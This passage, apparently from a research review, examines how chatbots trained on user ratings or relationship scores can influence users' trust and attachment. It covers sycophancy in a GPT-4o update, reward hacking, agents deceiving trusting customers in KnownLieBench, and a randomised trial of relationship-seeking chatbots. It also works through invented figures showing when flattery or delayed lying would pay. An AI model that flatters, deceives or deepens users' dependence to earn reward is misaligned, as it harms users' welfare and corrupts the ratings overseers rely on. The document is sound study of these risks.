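Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted which users would keep using the chatbot. Users who hearted a 10 percentage point higher share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who liked the chatbot from the start may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

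The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given up to ten previous turns of the conversation. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to them.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
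|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to close a conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish several times, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%.

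The chatbot trained on affection led people to talk less rather than more, probably because its reward came from one reply at a time and gave it no credit for later conversation.

The 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, and part of it could have come from shorter conversations. Suppose one conversation in a hundred ends with a heart. If the average conversation shrinks from ten replies to eight, the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, a 25% increase, without anyone liking the chatbot more. The 9.7% increase is less certain. Its p-value is 0.034, calculated as if every message were independent, even though one user may send many.

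Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people seem most likely to form bonds. But Han and colleagues measured reactions, and users can give a heart to a more cheerful reply without becoming more attached.

A chatbot can develop such habits even when it has no influence on its raters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained a counselling chatbot on a reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists, who were judging replies to other people. The reward kept rising, but the chatbot's score on a separate counselling test peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Its score for the therapeutic relationship also fell, from 3.76 to 3.51, and it came to start about 60% of its replies with "Okay". The goodbyes at Meta may likewise result more from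 a flaw in the reward model than from the chatbot having changed anyone.

Baldo and colleagues got better results by having a second language model look for such habits during training and write penalties for them, which kept the final test score at 3.80. This method works for habits visible in the text, but a reply that slowly makes one user more dependent may look like any other friendly reply.

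### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, it had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

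OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. The users' approval was weak evidence that the update was an improvement, because the chatbot was already flattering them and they judged it partly through the same kind of rating it had been trained to earn.

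This is a company's account of its own mistake. It fits the results from simulated users, but it reports no experiment that separates the effect of the new reward from those of the other changes, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, but if they grow fond of a chatbot that flatters them, training on long-term satisfaction could reward the chatbot for their attachment. This would resemble the examples where a longer horizon created an incentive that was absent under a shorter one.

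### Reward models that react to the user's state

So far, the user's state has affected training through her ratings, but a reward model can also respond to a description of that state. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) gave several reward models identical replies paired with different psychological profiles of the user. The scores changed with the profile, but the direction of the change differed between models. One model gave its highest scores to replies to a vulnerable user, while another gave its lowest scores to replies to the same user.

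Harry and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally train chatbots to favour or neglect vulnerable users, depending on which reward model they choose. The danger also depends on how the developer uses the scores. A bonus for a user's state cancels out, as an attached user's two extra stars do, if training only compares replies to that user at the same moment.

If a reward model scores the same reply differently depending on the user's state, the difference doesn't cancel out when a chatbot can change that state and earns reward over a whole conversation. Suppose the reward model gives a reply 6 points if the user seems calm and 7 if she seems anxious. A chatbot that makes her anxious at the first of ten turns then gains up to 9 points over the other nine. If the two scores were swapped, it would gain as much by calming her. The developer would not have chosen either incentive, and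 would not see it by reading the reward model's scores for single replies.

These profiles describe how people came across in Reddit posts, so they cover moods, values and personality but not a relationship with an AI. Harry and colleagues compared three posts from each of 1,667 people and attributed about 74% of the variation in the profiles to differences between posts by the same person. They take this as evidence that state matters more than trait. However, the 74% includes measurement error, which may be large because their two methods of measuring each characteristic gave scores that correlated at only 0.06 on average. They reply that the two methods agreed much better on the overall shape of each profile, with an average correlation of 0.71.

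### A simulator that scores the relationship

In two recent simulators, the user's state is a number that the chatbot can raise or lower. The first is EIBench, a test of how well chatbots manage other people's emotions. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, have a language model play a user with two scores from 0 to 100: *a* for negative emotion, such as anger, and *t* for the relationship, meaning roughly how willing she is to trust and engage with the chatbot. After each reply, the simulator chooses a change in each score and adds it:

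aₙ = aₙ₋₁ + Δaₙ and tₙ = tₙ₋₁ + Δtₙ,

with both kept between 0 and 100. A polite but generic reply moves a score by 1 or 2 points, and a reply that deals with the user's concern moves it by 3 to 5. The normal limit is 8, because the simulator's instructions say that one nice line should not win the user over.

The chatbot's score depends only on where the user ends up. Each scenario specifies a starting point (scored 0), a realistic success (1) and a failure (−1). For example, a user might start with anger at 80 and the relationship at 20, with success defined as reaching 40 and 60. If she finishes at 60 and 50, she has moved half the distance to success on anger and three-quarters on the relationship, which averages to a score of 0.625.

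Zhu and colleagues used this score, multiplied by 100, to compare 15 chatbots. Most chatbots did well at comforting people and building rapport. All of them scored below zero when they had to refuse a demand, such as one for a refund after the deadline, which means the user ended up in a worse state than she started in.

They also used the score as a reward to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from −22.4 to 22.4. With a simulator from another company, which it had not trained on, its score rose from −23.7 to 16.6, so it had learned more than the quirks of one simulator. The smaller gain suggests that it had learned some of those quirks too.

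The final state determined the reward for the whole conversation, but the changes after each reply determined how much credit each reply got. If the relationship score changed by 6, 2 and −2 over three replies, the average change was 2, so the first reply gained credit, the third lost the same amount and the second was unaffected. Without credit for individual replies, the model reached only −4.9.

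As a check, 42 people played the users and chose between pairs of chatbots. Their ranking correlated at 0.82 with the main simulator's. But they were acting out a role for one conversation of a few turns. The result therefore supports the score as a judgement of how a chatbot handles a scene, but it is much weaker evidence that *t* would track a real relationship.

### A customer whose trust affects what she checks

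The second simulator makes trust part of a test of honesty. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes KnownLieBench, in which a customer-service agent deals with customers who may be entitled to something the company would rather not give them. The agent must first answer a neutral question about what the customer is owed. A false denial counts as deception only if the agent answered that question correctly, so ignorance can't explain the denial.

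A language model plays the customer, who starts with high, medium or low trust in the agent. Customers at every level can look up the policy, but those with more trust are less likely to do so. Trust and memory carry over through a series of 14 cases, a much longer history than in any of the chatbot experiments above. Trust changes after each case. It falls most if the customer has caught the agent making a false claim, and recovers gradually when the interaction is without problems or the agent tells her about the option she is owed. In the main experiments, the size of the change depends on her current trust.

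The experiment therefore sets the starting level of trust and measures how much it has changed by the end of the series. Of the 18 models, some rarely made false claims when they had only a business incentive to do so, while others made them in several of the eight kinds of business. Most models deceived more when told to. Training for honesty reduced deception under the incentive. Training that rewarded deception did not make lies more frequent under the incentive, but it made lies more successful in conversations without one.

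The link between trust and checking is built into the simulator, so the results can't show that real customers check less when they trust more. Each model's average change in trust for a given prompt and starting level is also based on only eight series of cases.

If the assumption is right, trust makes deception more rewarding. Suppose a lie gains the company 10 points if the customer misses it and loses 20 if she catches it. Lying to a wary customer who catches 60% of lies loses 8 points on average, while lying to a trusting customer who catches 10% gains 7. An agent planning across the whole series could do best by being honest at first and lying later, like the robot that waited several evenings before bluffing about the plates.

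### Rewarding the relationship itself

In most of the earlier models, an AI had an incentive to influence trust only because trust affected something else, such as ratings or reliance. When the relationship score is the reward, the AI pursues it for its own sake. A path-specific objective can't remove this incentive without also removing the reward, because the designer made the relationship itself the goal.

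Such a reward encourages whatever raises the score, including some good behaviour. In one EIBench scenario, a customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, although the limit is 14 days. The untrained model repeated the rule until her anger reached 91 and the relationship score fell to 8. The trained model asked what had gone wrong, learned that a feature was missing, and offered her a credit and to request a fix. Her anger ended at 52 and the relationship score at 58.

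But the conversation ended before she could find out whether the credit arrived, so an empty promise would have earned the same score if she believed it. The booking chatbot's lies worked the same way, since its users rated it before they could discover they had no booking.

A relationship score also penalises unwelcome truths. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan at the start of an eight-turn conversation. An honest warning lowers the relationship by 3 points, while praise raises it by 4. Each of the seven later replies adds 2 points in both cases, so the relationship ends 11 points higher after the warning and 18 points higher after the praise. If the score is the total rise divided by a target of 40, the conversation with the warning scores 0.275 and the one with praise scores 0.45.

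The designer could add a separate score for the advice, with 1 for the warning and 0 for the praise. The warning then scores higher overall if the advice score makes up more than about 15% of the total. This weight is modest, but someone other than the user has to judge the advice. Meta's training included separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, whereas both halves of the EIBench score measure how the user feels.

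Rewarding an agent for trust under a rule like KnownLieBench's would have a similar weakness. Trust falls most when the customer catches a lie, so the agent could avoid the largest loss by telling the truth or by lying only to customers who don't check.

EIBench's final score doesn't reward a chatbot for raising the relationship above the level that counts as success, so it gives the chatbot no reason to make a user as attached as possible. A company that rewarded a running total of trust or closeness over months, with no upper limit, would lose that protection. Han and colleagues suggest extending their method to long-term measures such as retention, engagement and trust.

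Using the score to measure models is safer than training on it, unless the developer also uses it to choose between them. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's average score closely predicted changes in the rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot, and they recommend using it, along with other checks, to decide which versions to release. If a company trains many versions and keeps releasing the one that users feel closest to, it selects for closeness even if it never trained any version for closeness.

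## A randomised trial of relationship-seeking chatbots

In the simulators just described, the user's attachment to the chatbot changes according to rules the designers wrote. To learn how attachment changes in real people, researchers have to give them a chatbot and follow them for weeks. One team has done this with 3,534 British adults.

### Social reward hacking

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) named the worry behind the trial *social reward hacking* in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. Reward hacking is when an AI earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, the AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn it short-term reward but harm the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. The reward could be longer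 conversations, more personal information or better ratings.

Their examples include flattery and emotional appeals that stop a user from deleting an app. They think social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can at least recognise and guard against a scammer.

Kirk and colleagues also argue that a relationship with an AI changes both what a person wants from it and how she judges what she gets, so a developer is trying to align the AI with wants and standards that keep changing. They call for formal models of how AI influences people, citing Everitt's and Carroll's work, and for experiments on real users. Several of the same researchers ran the trial, which was such an experiment. It could show whether social cues make a chatbot more appealing, whether they make people attached to it, and whether those people end up better off.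 It could not detect reward hacking, because its chatbots were not learning to maximise anything.

### Setting the dose

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes how the researchers made one chatbot, Llama-3.1-70B, more or less eager for a relationship. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained one further list, the steering vector v, and added a multiple of it at one of the middle layers:

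new activations = old activations + λv.

They trained v on pairs of replies to the same message. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing personal interest, and the other avoided one. They adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The chatbot was warmest at λ = 1, cold and formal at λ = −1, and unchanged at λ = 0.

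Users can talk a chatbot out of being warm if its warmth comes only from a developer's instructions. When simulated users asked chatbots to change their manner, instructed chatbots shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale and steered ones by less than 0.25. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that they saw the chatbot as more relationship-seeking in even steps as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

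Steering increased the chatbot's sycophancy as well as its warmth. The chatbot's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a somewhat wider range of λ than the trial used. Some of the effects below may therefore come from the chatbot agreeing with people more, rather than being friendlier.

In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to either emotional conversations or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the last session. Another 1,506 people had one session under the same conditions and answered a survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or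 the other, so comparisons between one session and a month of sessions are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. On Fridays they answered questions about attachment. The main question was whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Other questions were about feeling understood, relying on the chatbot and being comfortable telling it personal things.

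As a final test, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent longer on the study without earning more.

### Liking and wanting

The table shows average differences on the 0–100 scales. The first column compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones.

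| | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional compared with political conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in disclosing | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

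Relationship-seeking chatbots also raised sadness at the end of the week by 6.0 points. People liked these chatbots more and became more attached to them, but didn't find them more useful.

Liking and attachment then moved in different directions. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking chatbots and grown to like the others. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster at higher doses. The researchers describe this as a decoupling of "liking" from "wanting", terms from addiction research, where people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less.

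To reproduce this result, a model needs separate variables for how much a user enjoys the chatbot and how much she wants to keep it, and the two have to respond differently to repetition. The distinction also affects what an AI learns, since ratings of single replies mostly measure enjoyment, while renewals and return visits may depend more on wanting to keep the chatbot. A developer who compared chatbots by their first conversations would see an 11-point advantage for warmth, although the average over the month was 7.4. The advantage might grow if the developer rewarded return visits instead, but the trial can't test this because the researchers paid participants to come back.

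The researchers also sorted participants by their individual trends. For 23%, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming. They estimate one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 if their conversations are also emotional instead of political.

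"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, because a person can show one trend going up and the other going down without neglecting anything or losing control of her use. One in 23 is a difference of about 4 percentage points, roughly 25% against 21%, so most of the people who showed the pattern would probably have shown it with a cold chatbot too.

### The most attaching dose was moderate

Engagement, attachment, the wish for future companionship and the tendency to see the AI as a friend were all highest at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5), and people liked the chatbot less at λ = 1. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. They tested only five values of λ, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

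In the examples earlier in this report, each ingratiating reply strengthened the bond. The trial suggests that a model should instead use a dose curve that rises and then falls. If a dose λ adds λ − λ² to the bond, for instance, a dose of 0.5 adds 0.25 and a dose of 1 adds nothing. An AI that maximised attachment under such a curve would be much less warm than it could be. This makes the problem harder to notice, because the chatbot with the strongest effect would seem only moderately friendly. The researchers scored 100 chatbots released from 2023 to 2025, and the median one from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28.

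The peak is also an average over people who may respond differently. In the US sample of *CompanionSim* (2026), statements by a chatbot about its relationship with the user made people like and trust it less, which fits the drop at high doses. But companion-like behaviour in general lowered women's ratings and had no significant effect on men's. A chatbot that found the best dose for each user could probably create more attachment than any fixed dose did in the trial.

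### What builds up over a month

Some effects appeared only with repeated use. A month of relationship-seeking AI raised people's wish for future AI companionship, while a single session had no significant effect a month later. Belief that AI systems really are conscious also rose, by 4.9 points after a month and by a statistically non-significant 0.9 after one session. In emotional conversations, the extra reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and the extra comfort in disclosing grew from 4.2 to 9.3.

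Other effects appeared within the first week. Relationship-seeking chatbots moved people 14.5 points towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool, and this shift was complete by the end of that week. The fitted trends imply that these chatbots had also raised sadness by about 4.7 points in the first week, compared with 7.4 in the fourth. A model therefore needs a state that carries over between conversations, but some parts of it should change within days and others over weeks.

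Participants clearly noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but its memory had no effect on how much they liked it and little effect on most other outcomes. The relationship state is in the person, and it can build up even if the AI starts every conversation afresh.

Longer studies of companion users also show persistence, but they can't distinguish a growing bond from a lasting trait. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app more intensively at the start used it more for companionship at follow-up and told it more about themselves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that different kinds of engagement reinforce one another. That may be right, but the same correlations would appear if some users were lonely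 in both years and the app had not changed them. The trial avoids this problem because it randomly assigned who got a warm chatbot.

Attachment may also carry over from one AI to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 users of Replika or Character.AI to talk once a week to a plain chatbot with no designed personality. From the third week, their views of it began to converge on their views of their own companion. Only 84 participants remained in the fourth week, and those who disliked the plain chatbot may have been more likely to leave. If the result holds, part of the relationship state is what a person expects from AI companions in general, and earlier chatbots shape what they expect from a new one. The randomised trial's finding that participants' wish for future companionship rose points the same way, because that question was not about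 the chatbot they had been using.

### How people respond to losing an AI

The rise in sadness over the month came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. This complicates the claim that attachment grew, because in the first three weeks "finished this week" had meant only a weekend's break.

Suppose a participant's bond stays at 60, and her sadness equals the bond multiplied by how final the ending feels. If a weekend counts as half a loss and the last ending as a full one, she reports 30, 30, 30 and then 60. A straight line fitted to these answers rises by 9 points a week, although her bond never changed. The trial's results probably include both this effect and some real growth in the bond, since reliance and disclosure in emotional conversations also deepened over the month.

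A model should therefore keep attachment separate from the loss a person expects. Otherwise it would treat a farewell as the moment the bond formed. An AI can also influence the expected loss, because hinting that a bond is in danger can make a user feel its pull. De Freitas argues that the guilt appeals he describes in companion apps also draw on people's urge to look after someone who seems distressed. He predicts that such appeals will work better on people whose attachment an experimenter has already raised. The trial could have tested this prediction, but it included no guilt appeals.

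In the goodbye test, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye, and they reported much more sadness than those who didn't (66 points against 36). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, which implies that roughly 28% did so after one session, so much of the behaviour may be politeness. In the main comparison, relationship-seeking chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones. People said goodbye fairly often to the coldest chatbot, and 16% of those who did felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% with the other chatbots.

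In August 2025, OpenAI unintentionally tested how people react to losing a chatbot on a much larger scale when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users who had treated GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist called its successors cold and soulless, and that OpenAI temporarily restored it for paying users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments from the days after the switch. One Japanese user compared GPT-4o to a friend and reported crying all morning, while others complained only that GPT-5 reasoned badly.

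These complaints mix attachment with practical dependence. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found attachment in 402 of them, or 27%. Many of the others were about lost workflows or paying customers having no choice. The posts came from people upset enough to write them, so the 27% can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users were attached.

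De Freitas summarises a study that compared Reddit posts about this switch with posts about Replika's removal of erotic roleplay. The Replika change produced more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. After both changes, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express distress and longing for its return. This roughly fits a model with separate variables for attachment and loss, although people in distress may be more likely to describe a chatbot that way.

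Both companies kept their service running, so users lost only a particular personality. An experiment in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) suggests that this is enough to cause grief. Participants mourned a companion that an update had made colder. Letting them return to the old version reduced the mourning, but it still averaged 39, compared with 16 when nothing had changed. A model of attachment that treats versions of an assistant as interchangeable would leave out this loss.

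Knowing that the companion is artificial doesn't seem to protect people either. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had labelled as relevant to teenagers. Users described guilt and grief over companions they knew were not human, and distress when an outage or update interrupted the relationship.

### Wellbeing and the comparison with human relationships

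By the end of the month, relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on participants' emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection), with estimated effects of 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations respectively. Conversations with these chatbots improved people's mood at the time by 2.5 points more than conversations with the relationship-avoiding ones, but the benefit shrank over the month.

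People who talked about their emotions for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had a single session, the policy group was better off and the emotions group was no worse off, so the difference isn't evidence that emotional conversations did harm. The researchers suggest that people who talked about their emotions missed the benefits of other kinds of conversation.

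The researchers also raise the best objection to their own interpretation, which is that falling enjoyment and rising attachment could be signs of a maturing relationship. In a good marriage or friendship, the early excitement fades while attachment deepens, and people don't call this dependency. The researchers reply that healthy relationships also bring growing closeness and real benefits. In the trial, participants' feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with relationship-seeking AI, and the trial found no benefit to wellbeing.

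The first part of this reply is weaker than it looks, because the fitted trends imply that relationship-seeking chatbots were still about 9 points ahead on the feeling of being understood in the last week, even though that feeling fell faster with them. The second part depends on how much a month of short conversations could be expected to change. The trial had no group that talked to another person on the same schedule, and four weeks with a new friend might not change anyone's score on a loneliness questionnaire either. De Freitas does cite a study in which texting a randomly chosen student every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, but the students had met briefly beforehand.

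The trial found that people became attached to the chatbots without a visible benefit. This supports the part of social reward hacking about appeal and attachment but not the part about harm to wellbeing, at least for adults in the general population over one month.

Zhang and colleagues' results lean further towards harm, but they are harder to interpret. People who were more engaged with Character.AI at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing. Using the app one standard deviation more intensively went with wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. The survey measured all three at the same time, so people may have turned to the app because they had little company. A designer who wants to include welfare in a model could use either study to bound the size of the effect, but not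 to determine whether it is positive or negative.

### Whether attachment changes how people judge an AI's errors

The trial did not test whether attached participants became worse at noticing the chatbot's mistakes. This effect would matter most for an AI trained on user ratings, because its developer relies on users to rate bad answers lower.

Participants did not rate the relationship-seeking chatbots as more helpful, either at first or as the month went on. This is weak evidence against the idea that attachment adds a bonus to every rating, like the two extra stars in this report's first example, since that should have made these chatbots seem increasingly helpful. But the chatbots also differed in what they told people. If the warmer ones gave worse advice, perhaps because they were more sycophantic, a bonus from attachment could have hidden the difference.

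No published experiment seems to have raised people's attachment to an AI and then measured whether they catch its errors. The closest is *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), which gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Some participants got neutral answers, and others got the same answers with emojis and a friendly opening and closing. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one, even though they could check its answers online. But each person took part only once, so the study measured how a warm manner affects people who are new to a chatbot.

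Other studies suggest how attachment might affect reliance on an AI. In the version of Jones and colleagues' experiment without feedback, people rated the chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer as wrong more often than the accurate one, but they kept following its advice about as much as before. People can thus have some sense that an adviser is unreliable and still rely on it, and a bond with the adviser could strengthen that tendency. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes companion users who let the AI interpret their relationships for them, including one who told it, "If we break up and everything goes badly, I'll hold you responsible." These are a few people's conversations, and they don't show whether attachment led to the deference or the other way round.

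The steering researchers did collect data on influence. Each week, participants talked with the chatbot about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers plan to report this data separately. The results should show whether relationship-seeking AI is more persuasive, but moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so they can't test whether people follow the chatbot when it is wrong.

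A direct test would give people a warm or a cold chatbot for a month, then have both chatbots give identical answers in the same style, some of them false. If the people who had used the warm one missed more errors, the bond itself would be affecting their judgement. The trial also can't show how long attachment lasts after contact ends, because it ended when people stopped using the chatbots. In the earlier examples, how long attachment lasts determines whether an AI needs to ingratiate itself only at the start or throughout the relationship.

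## What the models share, where they differ, and what they miss about bonds

The table answers the five opening questions for each of the seven cases.

| Case | State | What moves it | Routes | Best policy for the AI | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal influence diagrams | A user's hidden interests | Items a recommender shows | Behaviour | In simulation, polarise users, then show them what they now click on | Trust; the size of any incentive |
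| Changing reward functions | The person's whole reward function | Any action by the AI | Ratings or welfare, depending on what the rewards stand for | Depends on which version of the person evaluates | Her view of being changed, except indirectly |
| Penalties and blocked paths | Preferences, or any state the designer calls delicate | Items shown or replies given | Behaviour and ratings | Stay near a baseline, or plan as if the state won't respond | A usable baseline for a bond with the AI itself |
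| Trust-aware robots | Trust, usually hidden | Success and failure, sometimes words | Behaviour | Earn trust before risky tasks, and occasionally lower it | Warmth and attachment |
| Assistance games and variants | What the person believes about the robot, or how readily she stops it | The robot's actions | Behaviour | Defer to a good judge with the same goal; bluff if goals differ | A bond that changes what she wants |
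| Chatbots trained on ratings | Fixed traits or moods; a relationship score in two simulators | Replies | Ratings and, in one simulator, how much a customer checks | Flatter or mislead the users who reward it | Real users over months |
| The randomised trial | Attachment and liking, from surveys | Warmth and repeated use | Ratings and welfare | None, because the chatbot wasn't learning | Whether attachment hides errors |

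### When changing the person pays

In the six cases where an AI maximises something, it may gain by changing the person. Suppose an assistant is choosing between a plain reply and one that changes her, and the choice affects later rewards only through her state, z. If V(z) is the most the assistant can expect to earn later from a person in state z, changing her pays when

V(z changed) − V(z unchanged) > reward lost now.

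The system that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist gives up 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later step. The inequality also explains the exceptions. Sparr's ordinary recommender had little to gain from shifting beliefs, so the left side of the inequality was close to zero. Meta's chatbot was rewarded with hearts for each reply separately, so it had no later rewards to plan for.

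The AI may gain by either raising or lowering the state. For example, a robot that often drops glasses does better if its partner trusts it less. None of the seven cases shows a system learning to deepen a real person's bond to get later reward.

The cases differ in what a designer can still measure after the person has changed. The team loses 9 points for a dropped glass however much the person trusts the robot, so the designer can check that trust against results. A chatbot's rating comes from the person the chatbot has changed, so the designer needs another judge of its advice. If the bond itself makes the person's life better or worse, even a perfect judge of the advice will miss that effect.

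The models also differ in whether the person anticipates influence. In most of them she reacts by a fixed rule, however often the AI exploits it. Losey and Sadigh's rational human allows for bluffs, though with an open prior she still believes one. Carroll, Chan and colleagues classify influence partly by whether she is aware of it. Influence she knows about and agrees to is persuasion, influence she knows about but doesn't agree to is coercion, and manipulation seems to require that she is at least partly unaware. A model with a fixed rule for her reactions can't represent these distinctions.

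Knowing that an AI may be trying to influence them may not protect people much. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had had romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she still thought he might need company more than she did.

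### A combined diagram

One diagram can hold the parts that these models treat separately. An assistant's replies over some period determine its reliability, meaning how often it is right, and its warmth. These affect the user along three main paths:

replies → reliability → trust → reliance → welfare

replies → warmth → trust → reliance → welfare

replies → warmth → attachment → welfare

Reliability also has a direct arrow to welfare, because relying on an assistant helps only if the assistant is right. Arrows run from reliability, warmth, trust and attachment to ratings. A developer who trains on ratings makes them the utility node, so welfare counts only to the extent that ratings reflect it. Trust and attachment carry over from one period to the next.

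The evidence for these arrows is uneven.

| Arrow | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reliability → trust | Trust in the table-clearing robot rose when it succeeded and fell when it failed |
| Warmth → trust | People agreed more often with a chatbot's wrong answers when its manner was warm, which suggests more trust but doesn't measure it |
| Warmth → attachment | Relationship-seeking chatbots raised sadness at the end of the week in the trial |
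| Trust → reliance | People stopped the table-clearing robot less often if it moved the bottles first |
| Attachment → ratings | No direct test; the trial's helpfulness ratings are weak evidence against a large effect |
| Attachment → welfare | No detectable effect of warm chatbots after a month, but grief when companions changed |

*From Reliance to Overreliance* gives some support for separating trust from attachment. It classifies companion users' conversations, with different categories for seeking comfort from the AI and treating its advice as credible. Another category covers users who let the AI judge emotional matters, such as whether they are overthinking a worry about a relationship. Letting the AI judge these matters probably involves both trust and attachment, so the nodes may need an arrow between them. Distress about the attachment appeared 27 times, but in only two conversations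 (2.8%), so an average over all users would hide such cases.

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants described something close to the second path. She told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that backing away was a smart way to protect herself, and she came to trust it more and ask for its judgement more often. This is one person's account, and it includes no test of whether the companion's judgement was good.

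### Earned and manipulated trust

Everitt and colleagues' graphical test gives the same result whether an assistant gains trust by being right or by being charming. This is a fair objection to the test. The extra nodes don't resolve it, but they identify other variables to measure.

Suppose a user's trust is her estimate of how often an assistant is right, and after a month it equals 0.8 × reliability + 0.4 × warmth. Trust, reliability and warmth are each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the numbers are invented.

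| Assistant | Reliability | Warmth | Trust | Trust without the warmth | Trust minus reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | −0.14 |
| Charming | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.40 | +0.26 |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 |

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) call trust warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. As a yes-or-no test, this doesn't separate the three assistants either, because her trust in any of them would fall by 0.08 if its reliability fell by 0.1. The useful counterfactual is to remove the warmth, which would leave nearly all of her trust in the accurate assistant and about half of her trust in the charming one.

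Removing the warmth is the same as using the plainly styled baseline from the tutor example. It has the same weakness, because false praise makes an assistant both warmer and less reliable.

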